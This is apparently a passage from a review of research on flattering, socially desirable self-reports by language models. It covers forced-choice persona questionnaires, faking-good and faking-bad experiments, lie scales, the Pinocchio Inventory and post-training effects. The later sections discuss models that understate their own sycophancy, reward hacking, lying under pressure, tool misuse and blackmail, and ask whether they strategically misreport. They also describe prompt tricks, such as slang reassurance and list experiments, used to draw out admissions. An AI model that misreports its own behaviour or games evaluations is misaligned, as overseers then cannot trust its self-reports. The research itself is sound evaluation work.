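### What equally flattering pairs leave out

Because the statements are matched on desirability, in all 30 pairs either both point towards the approved ends of their traits or both point away from them. The recovery check does not detect this side effect. Okada and colleagues required at least 12 pairs to combine a positively keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, and exactly 12 do. But all 12 involve neuroticism, where a reverse-keyed statement is the flattering one.

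If a respondent raises all five traits by the same amount in the approved direction, $t_1$ and $t_2$ in the equation above rise together. Their difference stays the same, so the choices do too. A person who is admirable in every respect would therefore fill in the questionnaire almost identically to someone who is average in every respect.

IRT scoring is supposed to solve this problem. Counting choices gives everyone the same total across the five traits, so Okada and colleagues chose an IRT model for paired comparisons, which can place respondents on a common scale. But in these pairs, the only information about a respondent's overall level comes from differences in discrimination, or how strongly each statement reflects its trait. If one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other, raising both traits equally slightly changes the probability of choosing it.

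On the single statements, the FAKE-GOOD instruction moved all five traits in the approved direction at once. The near-zero effects in the forced-choice format could therefore mean that the models' self-flattery no longer distorts the scores, or that the scores hardly depend on how good the respondent claims to be overall. Both may be true, since the forced-choice pairs remove everything common to all traits, including shared flattery.

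A questionnaire can recover the targets well despite this blind spot. Suppose it perfectly measured how each trait compares with the persona's own average over the five traits (with neuroticism reversed), but did not measure the average itself. Its scores would still correlate at about .74 with the targets, given the trait correlations that Okada and colleagues used to generate their personas. That is above the .70 they regard as strong. Correlating the personas' average estimated levels with their average target levels would show directly how well the questionnaire recovers the overall level.

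A designer who wants to know whether a tutoring bot comes across as more patient than curious needs only the relative profile, so losing the overall level does no harm. Checking whether a model is as agreeable and conscientious as it claims requires the overall level. Adding pairs that set a flattering statement against an unflattering one would restore that information, but it would also let the model easily pick the socially approved answer again.

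### When the honest answers are already flattering

The contrast between instructions has a weakness of its own. Consider two imaginary models with the same FAKE-GOOD score and the same standard deviation of 0.8:

| | HONEST score | FAKE-GOOD score | Shift | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Model B looks a quarter as susceptible. This may be because it has a better character and so has less room to exaggerate. But if its true score is also 1.0, its honest answers were already too flattering by 0.6 points. The effect measures how much further a model's answers can move on request, so a model that always gives flattering answers gets the best result.

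Knowing each persona's intended traits partly solves this problem. The 50 personas include rude, lazy and anxious characters, so an accurate HONEST run leaves plenty of room for improvement, as the large shifts on single statements confirm. If a model ignored the descriptions and gave every persona the same flattering profile, the researchers would notice its poor recovery of those traits.

A correlation between the personas' target scores and the scores a model gives them could miss milder inflation, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. If three personas have targets of −1, 0 and 1 and a model gives them −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, the correlation is 1 although every score is 0.6 too high. The correlation starts to fall only when inflation pushes the best personas' scores against the top of the scale.

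Comparing the models' average HONEST scores on the single statements would expose such a model. All nine models received the same 50 personas, so these averages should be about equal. A model whose average was clearly higher on the approved traits would be describing its personas too favorably, or at least taking the flattering adjectives more literally than the others did. The estimated scores can't simply be subtracted from the targets instead, because the zero point of the IRT scale depends on all the answers, including the faked ones.

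In the persona runs, "as you really are" has a definite meaning because the model is given a description of the person, and an honest answer is one that follows it. A model answering as itself has no such target, because it has no description to follow. Okada and colleagues limit their claims mainly to models steered towards a particular character, which seems right.

Some of the findings should carry over better than others to a model answering as itself. Pairing equally attractive statements removes the obviously approved choice whoever is answering. The size of the shifts is less likely to transfer, because the FAKE-GOOD runs asked a model to imagine how, say, a disorganised introvert would try to impress somebody. Recovery may not transfer at all, because a persona gives the model a reason to prefer "Respect others" to "Remain calm under pressure", and a model answering as itself may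 have no such reason.

Even a large shift in the FAKE-GOOD condition shows only what a model can do when asked, as do the requested scores in Han and colleagues' test. Okada and colleagues call the instruction to fake a controlled stress test, and suggest using the same scoring in ordinary questionnaires without it.

### Implied reasons to look good or bad

Popa, Cola and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (September 2026). They used no personas, and in their main experiment they described circumstances that would make certain answers advantageous without telling the models how to respond. They measured the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, so a flattering shift here lowers the score.

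Their test was TRAIT, a benchmark with about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. Each situation has four possible responses, two of them typical of someone high in the trait, and the score is the percentage of situations in which the model picks one of those two. They gave it to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

Two settings were meant to encourage the model to make a good impression: an application for a position at a psychological treatment centre and a court review of its readiness for release. Two more gave it a reason to look bad: selection for a leadership job that involved harmful cuts, and a forensic assessment in which signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of prison.

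Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when they were given a reason to look good, especially in the job setting. Increases were less consistent. Both scores usually rose in the leadership setting, but results in the forensic setting were mixed.

The psychopathy scores are a real example of the problem with Model B. All seven models scored lower in the treatment-centre setting, but most had started near zero, so several of the drops were necessarily tiny. Mistral Large 3 started with a relatively high score and dropped substantially in both favourable settings. Ranking the models by the size of their drop would make Mistral look the most prone to faking, when it may just have been the only one whose score had much room to fall.

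Popa and colleagues also report an index of direction that needs care near zero. If $n_{01}$ answers change from low-trait to high-trait and $n_{10}$ change the other way, their formula simplifies to

$$Q_M = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{n_{01} + n_{10} + 1}$$

A model that goes from nine high-trait answers out of 1,000 to none gets an index of −0.9, close to the minimum of −1, although its score has fallen by less than one percentage point. Like the effect size in the persona experiment, the index can be extreme when a change is small but consistent, so it has to be read alongside the raw change.

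The baseline was also not neutral, because it told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge, score or share them. A drop in the job setting could therefore come from the prospect of evaluation, from the loss of the promised privacy, or from both. A condition that mentioned neither evaluation nor privacy would have separated the two effects.

The settings may also have changed what the models were describing. TRAIT asks how to act in a situation, and a model that has just read about a treatment centre might answer as a prospective therapist. Its answers would then become kinder because the role calls for it, even if the model wasn't trying to make a good impression.

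In a further experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to look bad. For the leadership job, they told them to project "a ruthless strategic profile", and most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. This shows that the models could give such answers, so inability does not explain why the earlier rises were small. The result is weak evidence about the models' own leanings, since "ruthless" and "strategic" nearly define Machiavellianism.

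When GPT-4.1 was told to feign impairment in the forensic setting, between 37.4% and 61.1% of its answers were missing or filtered out, depending on the trait. The remaining answers still showed some of the strongest increases of any model, but scores based only on them may misrepresent how GPT-4.1 would have responded to the whole test.

### Lie scales given to models

Many items on a lie scale don't keep their meaning when a language model answers them. This weakens the scale's apparent advantage, which is that it requires only one run and no honest baseline.

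When Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues adapted the Marlowe-Crowne scale for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), they removed 17 of its 33 statements because these described emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to a language model. With more than half the statements gone, a model's score can't be compared with the published averages for people.

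The abbreviated Eysenck questionnaire (EPQR-A) includes a six-item Lie scale. Respondents report whether they have ever been greedy, cheated at a game, taken advantage of someone, blamed someone else for their own mistake, or taken anything, "even a pin or button", that belonged to someone else. They also report whether they always practise what they preach. Scores run from 0 to 6, and a respondent who gives the virtuous answer to every item scores 6.

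In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) started with 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had given while simulating university students. These averaged 5.89 on the Lie scale. Five models then turned each set of answers into a description of a person and filled in the questionnaire again as that person. Average Lie scores stayed between 4.99 and 5.95.

The second round mostly shows that the descriptions preserved the original answers. Some sentences in the descriptions closely resembled questionnaire items, including the one about practising what one preaches. The high Lie scores persisted even when the answers behind a description contradicted each other. In one condition, the researchers set every answer on the psychoticism scale, which is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, to its maximum and left the other answers unchanged. The resulting characters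 still mostly denied ever having cheated or taken advantage of anyone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average Lie score fell by much, from 5.90 to 5.42.

The simulated students' score of 5.89 is more informative. The questions keep their ordinary meaning for students, who can pocket a pin or cheat at cards. Most people have done something of the kind, so it is not believable that hundreds of students would almost never admit to any of it. The lie scale therefore works as intended, but it detects an idealised picture of students rather than a false statement by GPT-4o about itself.

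If a chatbot answers as itself, the same questions have different problems. It can truthfully deny having taken a pin, since it has never been able to pick one up. "Have you ever blamed someone" could apply to something it wrote in a conversation, but a model normally has no record of its past conversations, so it cannot check whether "never" is true. It makes sense to ask whether a chatbot practises what it preaches, and answering that requires comparing its statements with its behaviour.

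A lie scale for models would need claims known to be false of nearly all of them. "I have never stated a falsehood with confidence" would be a candidate, because researchers can measure how often models confidently state falsehoods. They could then use that base rate to interpret high scores.

Malberg and colleagues used their 16 remaining statements in one of the early attempts to vary the audience. They told a model either that its answer would stay confidential or that they would publish it and link it to the model. GPT-4o scored 0.09 on their index, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the public answer is more flattering.

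That result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones tested. It was ambiguous even then, because a model scores zero whether it flatters itself in both conditions or is candid in both. The models may also have ignored the promise of confidentiality.

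## Answering as oneself and as a simulated person

A researcher can also keep the questions the same and change whom the answers describe. A model that denies being overwhelmed by its emotions may still say that a typical person often is. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) used this contrast in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* to study where models' self-descriptions come from, and concluded that post-training causes much of the flattery in them.

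### Fifty models and forty-five questionnaires

The idea came from an earlier study by an overlapping team, *The Pinocchio Dimension* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*). They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, 1,411 items in total. The models saw one item at a time and replied with a number. A neutral prompt told them only that they were completing a psychometric questionnaire, and another prompt asked how a typical human would answer.

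The models' answers differed much more under the neutral prompt than when the models simulated a person, which lowered the variance of a typical item by about 61%. For "When I read, I tend to hear a voice in my 'mind's ear'", the variance was 13 times as large under the neutral prompt as in the simulation. The models apparently have a similar picture of how people read, but no shared way to answer the question when they aren't simulating a person.

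The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in those scores. In the individual answers, the largest dimension accounted for only about 19%. Items about feelings, bodily sensations and inner speech seemed to cluster at one end of the dimension, so the researchers named it the Pinocchio Axis, after the puppet who wants to be a real boy.

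Human ratings later complicated that reading. Three psychology students rated 300 items on several qualities, including how much each item concerned inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray the respondent. Favourability predicted an item's place on the dimension more strongly (standardised coefficient −0.41) than inner-life content did (0.23). Models at the "experience" end were therefore also more willing to agree with unflattering statements.

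### Unflattering claims and pleasant ones

When the team reanalysed the original answers for the July study, the single dimension split into two. They wrote a 24-item scale for each, scored from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Scale A measures willingness to claim distress, flaws and aims that risk breaking social norms. Its items include "My heart pounds or races", "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scale B measures claims to warmth, absorption and meaning, with items such as "I genuinely like the people I deal with" and "I know clearly what gives my life meaning". The researchers warn on the instrument's web page, *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, that a higher score is not better on either scale.

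A few well-known models show how differently the two scales can come out:

| Model | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers are the most flattering overall, since it denies nearly everything unpleasant and claims nearly everything pleasant. GPT-5.4 Pro denies as much but claims far fewer pleasant things.

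A chatbot has no heart, so it can accurately deny that its heart pounds. A low A score could therefore come from a model that treats human states as inapplicable to it. But such a model should also reject the scale B statement "I enjoy having lots of people around to talk with", and Gemini 2.5 Pro's B score makes it unlikely that it did.

A general tendency to disagree can't explain such low A scores either. Four of the 24 items are reverse-keyed, so a model that completely disagreed with every statement would score 4/24, or about 0.17. To score 0.09, a model has to agree with some of the reversed items, such as "I stay out of gossip about other people's affairs".

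Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the two scales to two effects of post-training. In what they call persona installation, the model learns to describe itself as warm and contented. In attribution gating, it learns not to make "unsafe" claims about itself, although it can still make them about others. They describe gating as socially desirable responding by proxy, because the people who prepared the training data manage the impression and the model needs no motive.

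### Three sets of wording

To check that the scales didn't depend on particular sentences, the researchers prepared three versions of every item: the original, a paraphrase, and a new statement about the same aspect of the construct. For "Unable to relax," the paraphrase was "I find it hard to relax" and the new statement was "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong."

They gave all three versions to the 41 models from the earlier study that were still available. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 to 0.94 for scale A and 0.82 to 0.90 for scale B. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 on average across versions, compared with 0.27 for different scales. On the original items, scores on each scale correlated at 0.93 with those from the first study, which the researchers say took place eight months earlier. The interval must have been shorter for at least one model, because its identifier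 dates it to March 2026 and the retest took place in July.

These alphas should be read with the same caution as other high alphas. Twenty of the 24 items on each scale are scored in the same direction, so directional response bias adds to each scale's internal consistency. The researchers included two pairs of contradictory statements to measure acquiescence, and A scores correlated with this index at 0.44 to 0.64.

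Still, changing the wording had little effect on which models scored high or low, so memory of the published items is an unlikely source of the differences between models. Consistency did fall in Song and colleagues' experiment, but their rewriting was meant to hide what the items measured. Here, the reworded item "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason" describes a cheerful person as clearly as the original does.

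A correlation between versions would not show a change that affected every model equally. But the average difference between answers given as a person and answers given under the neutral prompt was 0.13 to 0.14 in all three versions, so rewording doesn't seem to have reduced the models' reluctance to claim unflattering things.

Individual items were much less stable. The researchers measured how much disagreement on each item shrank when the models simulated a person, then compared the results with those from the first study. The correlation was 0.54 for the identical items, 0.39 for the paraphrases and 0.11 for the new statements. Even an unchanged item's scores correlated at only about 0.56 with its earlier scores. In an experiment that masks one or two items, this noise could easily look like an effect of masking.

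Rewording did damage scale B when a new item described functioning instead of experience, with a phrase such as "I process". The item's scores then no longer tracked the rest of the scale. Replacing experiential language to suit a chatbot may therefore change what an item measures.

Changing a questionnaire's format can matter more than changing its wording. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built another questionnaire for models, with alphas between 0.93 and 0.97. But the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios aimed at the same dimensions, with an average correlation of −0.07.

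### Denying for oneself what one says of others

The quarter of the 41 models with the lowest A scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 under the neutral prompt but at 0.47 when simulating a person. In the highest-scoring quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. Simulating a person narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.35 to 0.11, so the low scorers' denials under the neutral prompt don't come from an inability to endorse these items.

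Outside personality testing, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly finds that models understate their harmful behaviour much less when the question is about a generic subject.

Plisiecki and colleagues say that low-A models "withhold" in the first person what they produce for others. That word is too strong, because a simulated person's answer doesn't establish what is true of the model. For example, a typical person's heart sometimes races, so a model that says this of a person and denies it of itself may have answered accurately both times.

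The denials extend beyond bodies and feelings. In the original data, the simulation prompt raised low-scoring models' agreement with statements such as "I aspire to power" as much as it raised their agreement with emotional items. This suggests that the models' answers depend on what is socially approved as well as on what applies to them. But a model with no ambition for power could also deny it truthfully, while acknowledging that some people have it.

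High A scores are no better evidence of candour. The researchers call the neutral condition answering "as yourself", but its prompt didn't tell the model to answer as an AI or as itself. A model that gives nearly the same answers under both prompts may have been describing a person both times.

The researchers make no claim about experience. They state that an A score, high or low, is not evidence for or against suffering.

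They also report that models with lower A scores have a larger gap between their answers as a person and their own, with correlations of −0.84 to −0.94. Most of this is arithmetic. Let $S$ be a model's agreement with the unflattering items under the neutral prompt and $H$ its agreement when simulating a person, so that the gap is $H - S$. If $H$ and $S$ are unrelated across models, the expected correlation is

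$$\operatorname{corr}(H - S,\; S) = -\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_H^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations across models. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the spread between models under the simulation prompt was 40% of the spread under the neutral prompt. Putting $\sigma_H = 0.4\,\sigma_S$ into the formula gives −0.93, about what they observed. They acknowledge that the link is partly mechanical and rest their argument on the levels of agreement instead.

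### Sixty-seven models before and after post-training

The 41 models were all finished assistants, so they couldn't show what post-training had changed. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore tested 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations: 82 base models (which have had no post-training), 101 released assistants, and 23 versions saved partway through post-training. For each item, the final questionnaire used whichever of the three wordings had performed best. The researchers had usable scores from both before and after post-training for 67 models.

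Scores on scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average change was positive in every organisation. Scores on scale A rose by only 0.04 on average, but changes in individual models ranged from −0.39 to +0.41.

Some of the increase in B probably comes from a stronger tendency to agree. Only four of each scale's 24 items are reversed, so two-thirds of any bias toward agreeing or disagreeing remains in the score. After post-training, the models agreed more with every group of unflattering items on scale A, by 0.09 to 0.20. They also agreed more, by 0.22, with the reversed items, which claim calmness and good conduct.

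The algebra used earlier for reverse-keyed items roughly estimates the size of this effect. The overall change of 0.04 in A implies that agreement with its unflattering items rose by about 0.09. The estimated increase in directional bias is half the sum of 0.09 and 0.22, or about 0.16, and two-thirds of that is about 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from the change in each scale leaves an increase of about 0.10 in B and a decrease of about 0.06 in A.

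This estimate depends on four reversed items that aren't exact opposites of the other 20. The researchers adjusted several of their findings for acquiescence, but not the average increase in B, so the published increase of 0.20 may be up to twice the change in what the scale is meant to measure.

The difference between the scales is more reliable. Both have the same mix of positive and reversed items, so a bias that affected them equally would raise both by the same amount and couldn't explain why B rose by 0.16 more than A. That comparison suggests that post-training made the models' self-descriptions more socially desirable, favoring pleasant claims over unflattering ones more than before.

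The two sets of models also answered in different formats. In a pilot test, a base model produced usable answers only about 5% of the time when given a chat template, the markup that separates a user's turn from the assistant's. The researchers therefore gave base models a plain prompt and restricted their output to the numbers on the scale. Most post-trained models answered freely through chat templates. The measured change therefore includes the effect of the different formats. Testing the post-trained models in the base models' format as well would have helped to separate this effect from that of post-training.

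Answer format is less likely to explain the whole increase, because prosocial self-descriptions also rose in Song and colleagues' tuning comparison, which used one format throughout. But base models' typical B score of 0.47 may reflect noncommittal answers more than modest self-descriptions, as with GPT-4's answers to single Big Five questions.

Plisiecki and colleagues compared partly trained versions of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and they place the large movements in A at supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. They say that later stages refine these changes. But their score tables suggest that later training can also make a substantial difference. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B went from 0.55 as a base model to 0.46 after fine-tuning, then to 0.38 during reinforcement learning. Its successor, Olmo 3.1, finished at 0.25.

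### Larger models and the Qwen example

Among base models, size barely correlated with scale A (+0.11). Among post-trained models the correlation was −0.42, so larger assistants tended to claim less distress, fewer flaws and fewer norm-risky aims. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that companies may place stricter limits on what their most capable models say about themselves.

They had not planned this analysis and say that it needs confirmation on new models. The pattern held in several checks. It appeared in 11 of 14 groups of post-trained models, each group drawn from a single series and generation, so the release date of larger models doesn't explain it. After adjusting for refusals and acquiescence, a decline of 0.056 for every tenfold increase in size remained. The negative correlation comes entirely from post-trained models, so it doesn't depend on comparing the two answer formats.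 However, the largest models ran on outside services, while the smaller ones ran mostly on rented hardware.

Besides stricter training, another possible cause is that a larger assistant may be better at recognising that a statement about a racing heart doesn't apply to it. Base models have no settled assistant role to apply the statement to, which could explain why size makes no difference before post-training.

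Another concern is that 23 of the 206 models gave too few valid answers to receive a score, and all 23 were post-trained. The paper describes them in one place as refusal-heavy, and in another as mostly code and mathematics specialists and very small models that couldn't keep to the response format. Refusing to answer questions about distress may be the strongest form of gating, but refusals don't appear in a model's score. Relaxing the scoring rule brought back 15 of the 23 and hardly changed the size result. Base models could not refuse, because the researchers allowed them to output only numbers.

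Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had one of the sharpest changes. The base model scored 0.47 on scale A and agreed with the unflattering items about as much for itself as for a person, with a gap of −0.02. After one round of post-training, the released assistant scored 0.08 and refused more often. It readily attributed distress and flaws to people but not to itself, and the gap grew to 0.37.

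Its B score barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.47, so it learned the denials but not the warm self-description. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a similar-sized model from the same company's previous generation, changed in the opposite direction during post-training. Its A score rose from 0.35 to 0.42, and its gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.04.

Most models did not show the same pattern as the newer Qwen. Across the sample, the median gap was 0.08 for base models and 0.04 for post-trained ones. Post-training doesn't usually make a model less likely to say of itself what it says of people, but it makes some models much less likely to do so.

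### Approved answers to isolated questions

These experiments presented each item in a separate context, so no model could see its other answers or a growing list of questions. The batch effect in the Big Five experiment therefore can't explain the socially desirable self-descriptions. Asking questions separately may remove the additional desirability bias that comes from batching, but it doesn't remove any way of describing itself that the model learned in post-training.

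A single item such as "I tend to be lazy" can also reveal its construct without any neighbouring questions.

The neutral prompt also announced a psychometric questionnaire, so the experiment can't show that the models would give the same answers if they didn't recognize that they were being tested. The simulation prompt announced a questionnaire too, but the low-A models endorsed distress much more readily in response to it. The announcement alone therefore doesn't suppress such answers, though it might when a model is describing itself. Removing the announcement from the neutral prompt would test this.

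Plisiecki and colleagues interpret self-reports as trained response policies. A model that has learned to deny distress and claim contentment could do so in ordinary conversation as well as in a questionnaire. Its answers would then be just as flattering when the assessment was hidden, because they were not a reaction to being assessed.

A third prompt suggests that any such policy depends on how the models are asked. It told the 41 models to answer in terms of a "functional analog" to each human state, and to reflect their "actual processing, not on what an AI 'should' say". The models' scores varied about as much as before, but the models ranked in a different order. Their A scores correlated at only 0.60 with those under the neutral prompt, and their B scores at 0.43. The new instruction changed the ranking more than rewriting every item had, though the experiment doesn't show which set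 of answers was more accurate.

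## Whether less flattering self-reports predict behaviour better

A less flattering answer is more accurate only if it is closer to what the model does. Song and colleagues' generation-probability profiles partly checked this, but they show which prepared replies a model is likely to write, not how it behaves when tested. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar made a more direct comparison in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. They asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the answers with measured rates. Questions that drew less flattering answers revealed no more about the particular model, because the answers mostly described AI assistants in general.

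A self-report can differ from behaviour for three reasons:

- The model gives an approved answer although it carries better information about itself, which another question might bring out. This is withheld self-knowledge. As with socially desirable responding, the term assumes no motive.
- The model has no such information, so its self-knowledge is absent.
- The behavioural task measures something other than what the question asked about, so even a correct answer would not match the result.

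Hiding a cue to the approved answer can reveal a model's self-knowledge only if the model has it but leaves it out of its answers. Otherwise, hiding the cue might still make answers more realistic on average without revealing any self-knowledge.

### Flattering answers can still predict

As with the persona scores, if flattery shifts every answer by the same amount, the correlation with the truth doesn't change, so removing the shift can't improve it. Flattery lowers the correlation only when the shift varies between answers. In the extreme case, a model answers 0% to every question, so its answers can't be ranked.

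Answers can also be free of flattery on average without predicting how a model's behaviour differs between situations. If a model gives in to pressure 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in three situations but reports 30% for each, its answers are right on average but don't show where it is most likely to give in.

Blandfort and Pawar measured both kinds of accuracy with nine behavioural evaluations. These covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy (here, dropping a correct answer when the user objects), reward hacking (choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns points), lying under pressure, tool misuse, two behaviours of an airline booking agent, and extreme scenarios involving acts such as blackmail.

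The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each one. For sycophancy, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject. The basic question described the situation and asked the model in how many cases out of 100 it would show the behaviour. The researchers then correlated the predicted and measured rates across conditions. If the model predicted the same rate for every condition, they counted the correlation as zero.

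The researchers tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They chose their prompts using one part of the data and scored them once on a held-out part. They also dropped cases in which a model's behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank.

To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also varied how much information the model was given, from a short description to the exact test items. In the table, a negative average error means the predicted rates were too low. The absolute error ignores direction, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

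| Subject of the question | Information given | Correlation | Average error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Description | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| AI agents in general | Description | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| The model itself | Exact test items | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| AI agents in general | Exact test items | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

Asking about AI agents in general removed much of the understatement. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, answers about the model itself were 15 percentage points lower than answers about AI agents in general when the model was given only a description, and 9 points lower when it was given the test items. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results. But the typical prediction was no closer to the truth, because the general question also produced more overestimates, which offset the underestimates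 in the average.

On reward hacking, the less flattering predictions ranked the conditions better but were much further from the measured rates. When the models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves were too low by 2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.02. Their predictions about AI agents in general were too high by 31 points, with a correlation of 0.25. Showing the models the exact items made their self-predictions more flattering, at 21 points too low, but raised the correlation to 0.29.

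Some low answers may be statements of policy, which predict behaviour poorly but need not be attempts to look good. When asked what it would do, a model often said in effect "I would not" and put the rate at exactly 0%, but it estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Answering with a policy would also tend to raise self-predictions on a knowledge test, where the policy is to answer correctly, and self-predictions were higher there.

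### Whether the answers fit the model that gave them

When the models saw the test items, answers to the general question predicted behaviour as well as answers to the personal one, which suggests that the personal answers contained little information specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by scoring each model's description of itself against every other model's behaviour. A description based on self-knowledge should fit its own model better than the others, while a generic one should fit all of them about equally well.

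When a model was shown the exact items, its answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. In the data used to choose the prompts, the difference between these correlations was much larger on two evaluations, at 0.21 for tool misuse and 0.17 for factual knowledge. On the held-back data, it was −0.11 for tool misuse and 0.03 for factual knowledge.

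The researchers also averaged what the other models said about themselves, and this average predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Some of that gain probably comes from averaging, which smooths out quirks of individual answers, so the comparison of 0.27 with 0.25 is cleaner evidence.

A generic description would be no failure if all models behaved alike. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each evaluation was specific to the model:

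$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model.

The estimated share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, because most models find the same subjects hard. It was about 76% for demographic bias and 97% for the airline agent's policy violations. Those two evaluations therefore had plenty of model-specific behaviour for self-reports to describe, although the figures depend on which models are compared.

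On PropensityBench, a tool-misuse evaluation, every model consistently answered the basic question with a denial. GPT-5.5's denial was correct, since it did not use the forbidden tool in any of the ten test conditions. Most of the other models did use it, so their denials were false. The answers therefore don't distinguish models that use the tool from those that don't.

Models predicted behaviour no better from a written record of their own behaviour than from another model's. Six models read the measured rates of all six and predicted rates in conditions they hadn't seen. The correlation was 0.24 with their own record and 0.25 with another model's. The records were useful, but the models had no extra knowledge of themselves to add.

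When the researchers showed models the exact factual questions and asked them to predict how a named model would do, predictions about themselves correlated at 0.41 with their results, while predictions about other models correlated at only 0.21 with those models' results. This difference probably doesn't reflect self-knowledge, because the predictions about other models correlated more strongly with the predictor's own results, at 0.28. A model that reads a question probably works out part of the answer, so its own difficulties affect its prediction whichever model it is asked about.

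These results are good evidence that models lack most of the self-knowledge missing from their answers, with two qualifications. After controlling for the average behaviour of other models, answers based on the exact items still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Some of that correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but a good general understanding of the items could also produce it. And a model that had self-knowledge but deliberately gave the generic answer every time would produce the same results as a model without that self-knowledge.

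### Attempts to get past the denials

If models withhold self-knowledge, making it easier for them to admit bad behaviour should produce answers that better match each model's own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to make such admissions easier.

The most elaborate was a list experiment, a survey method that lets people admit to something without saying so directly. Respondents read a list of behaviours and say only how many apply to them. The researcher compares the average count for a list that includes the sensitive behaviour with the average for the same list without it. If the averages are 2.3 and 2.0, the estimated rate of the sensitive behaviour is 30%.

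Six models answered both kinds of list on four evaluations. The recovered rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10), which rules out a substantial hidden signal that this method could uncover. But the method works on people because they fear exposure. A model trained to deny misconduct whenever it comes up might react to the list as it would to a direct question, since the list still mentions misconduct.

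Changing the prompt's tone made self-reports more predictive in one case. When the prompt used slang and offered the reassurance that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick admitted to some tool misuse in 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same wording did not work on the other models tried. On sycophancy, no change of tone made Llama 3.3 70B's answers useful for predicting its behaviour. Across prompts, those that forced more admissions tended to lower the correlation between answers and behaviour.

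A forced choice was more dependable. The researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model would be more likely to take the action, so the model didn't have to state an incriminating rate. On PropensityBench, where the direct question had produced only denials, the forced-choice answers had a correlation of 0.21 with behaviour. But the general question about AI agents had a slightly higher correlation there, 0.26, so the information in the forced-choice answers may not have been about the model itself.

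The most direct test of withholding compared each model's answer about itself with its answer about AI agents in general. If the answer about itself contains extra self-knowledge, the difference between the two answers should correlate with how the model's behaviour differs from the average of other models. Across four versions of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

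Blandfort and Pawar conclude that suppression is real but limited to particular cases, and that removing it does not restore self-knowledge, which fits their results. Llama 4 Maverick's slang answers show that a denial can conceal a usable answer, and the general questions show that models can estimate rates they decline to give for themselves. Neither result shows that models have accurate information about themselves that better questions would reveal.

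The researchers say their experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. They propose looking for a model's behavioural rates in its internal activations. Finding them there would show that the model contains this information, even if no prompt had elicited it.

Training can improve some of the models' predictions about their own behaviour. The researchers trained four models on records of their own answers to a separate set of questions, then asked them to predict their own acquiescence. On categories left out of training, the correlation between Llama 3.3's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the behaviour being predicted, and it did not broadly improve results on the other evaluations. The improvement fits the view that the models lacked this knowledge before training, although training might instead have taught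 them to report knowledge they already had.

### Describing the test

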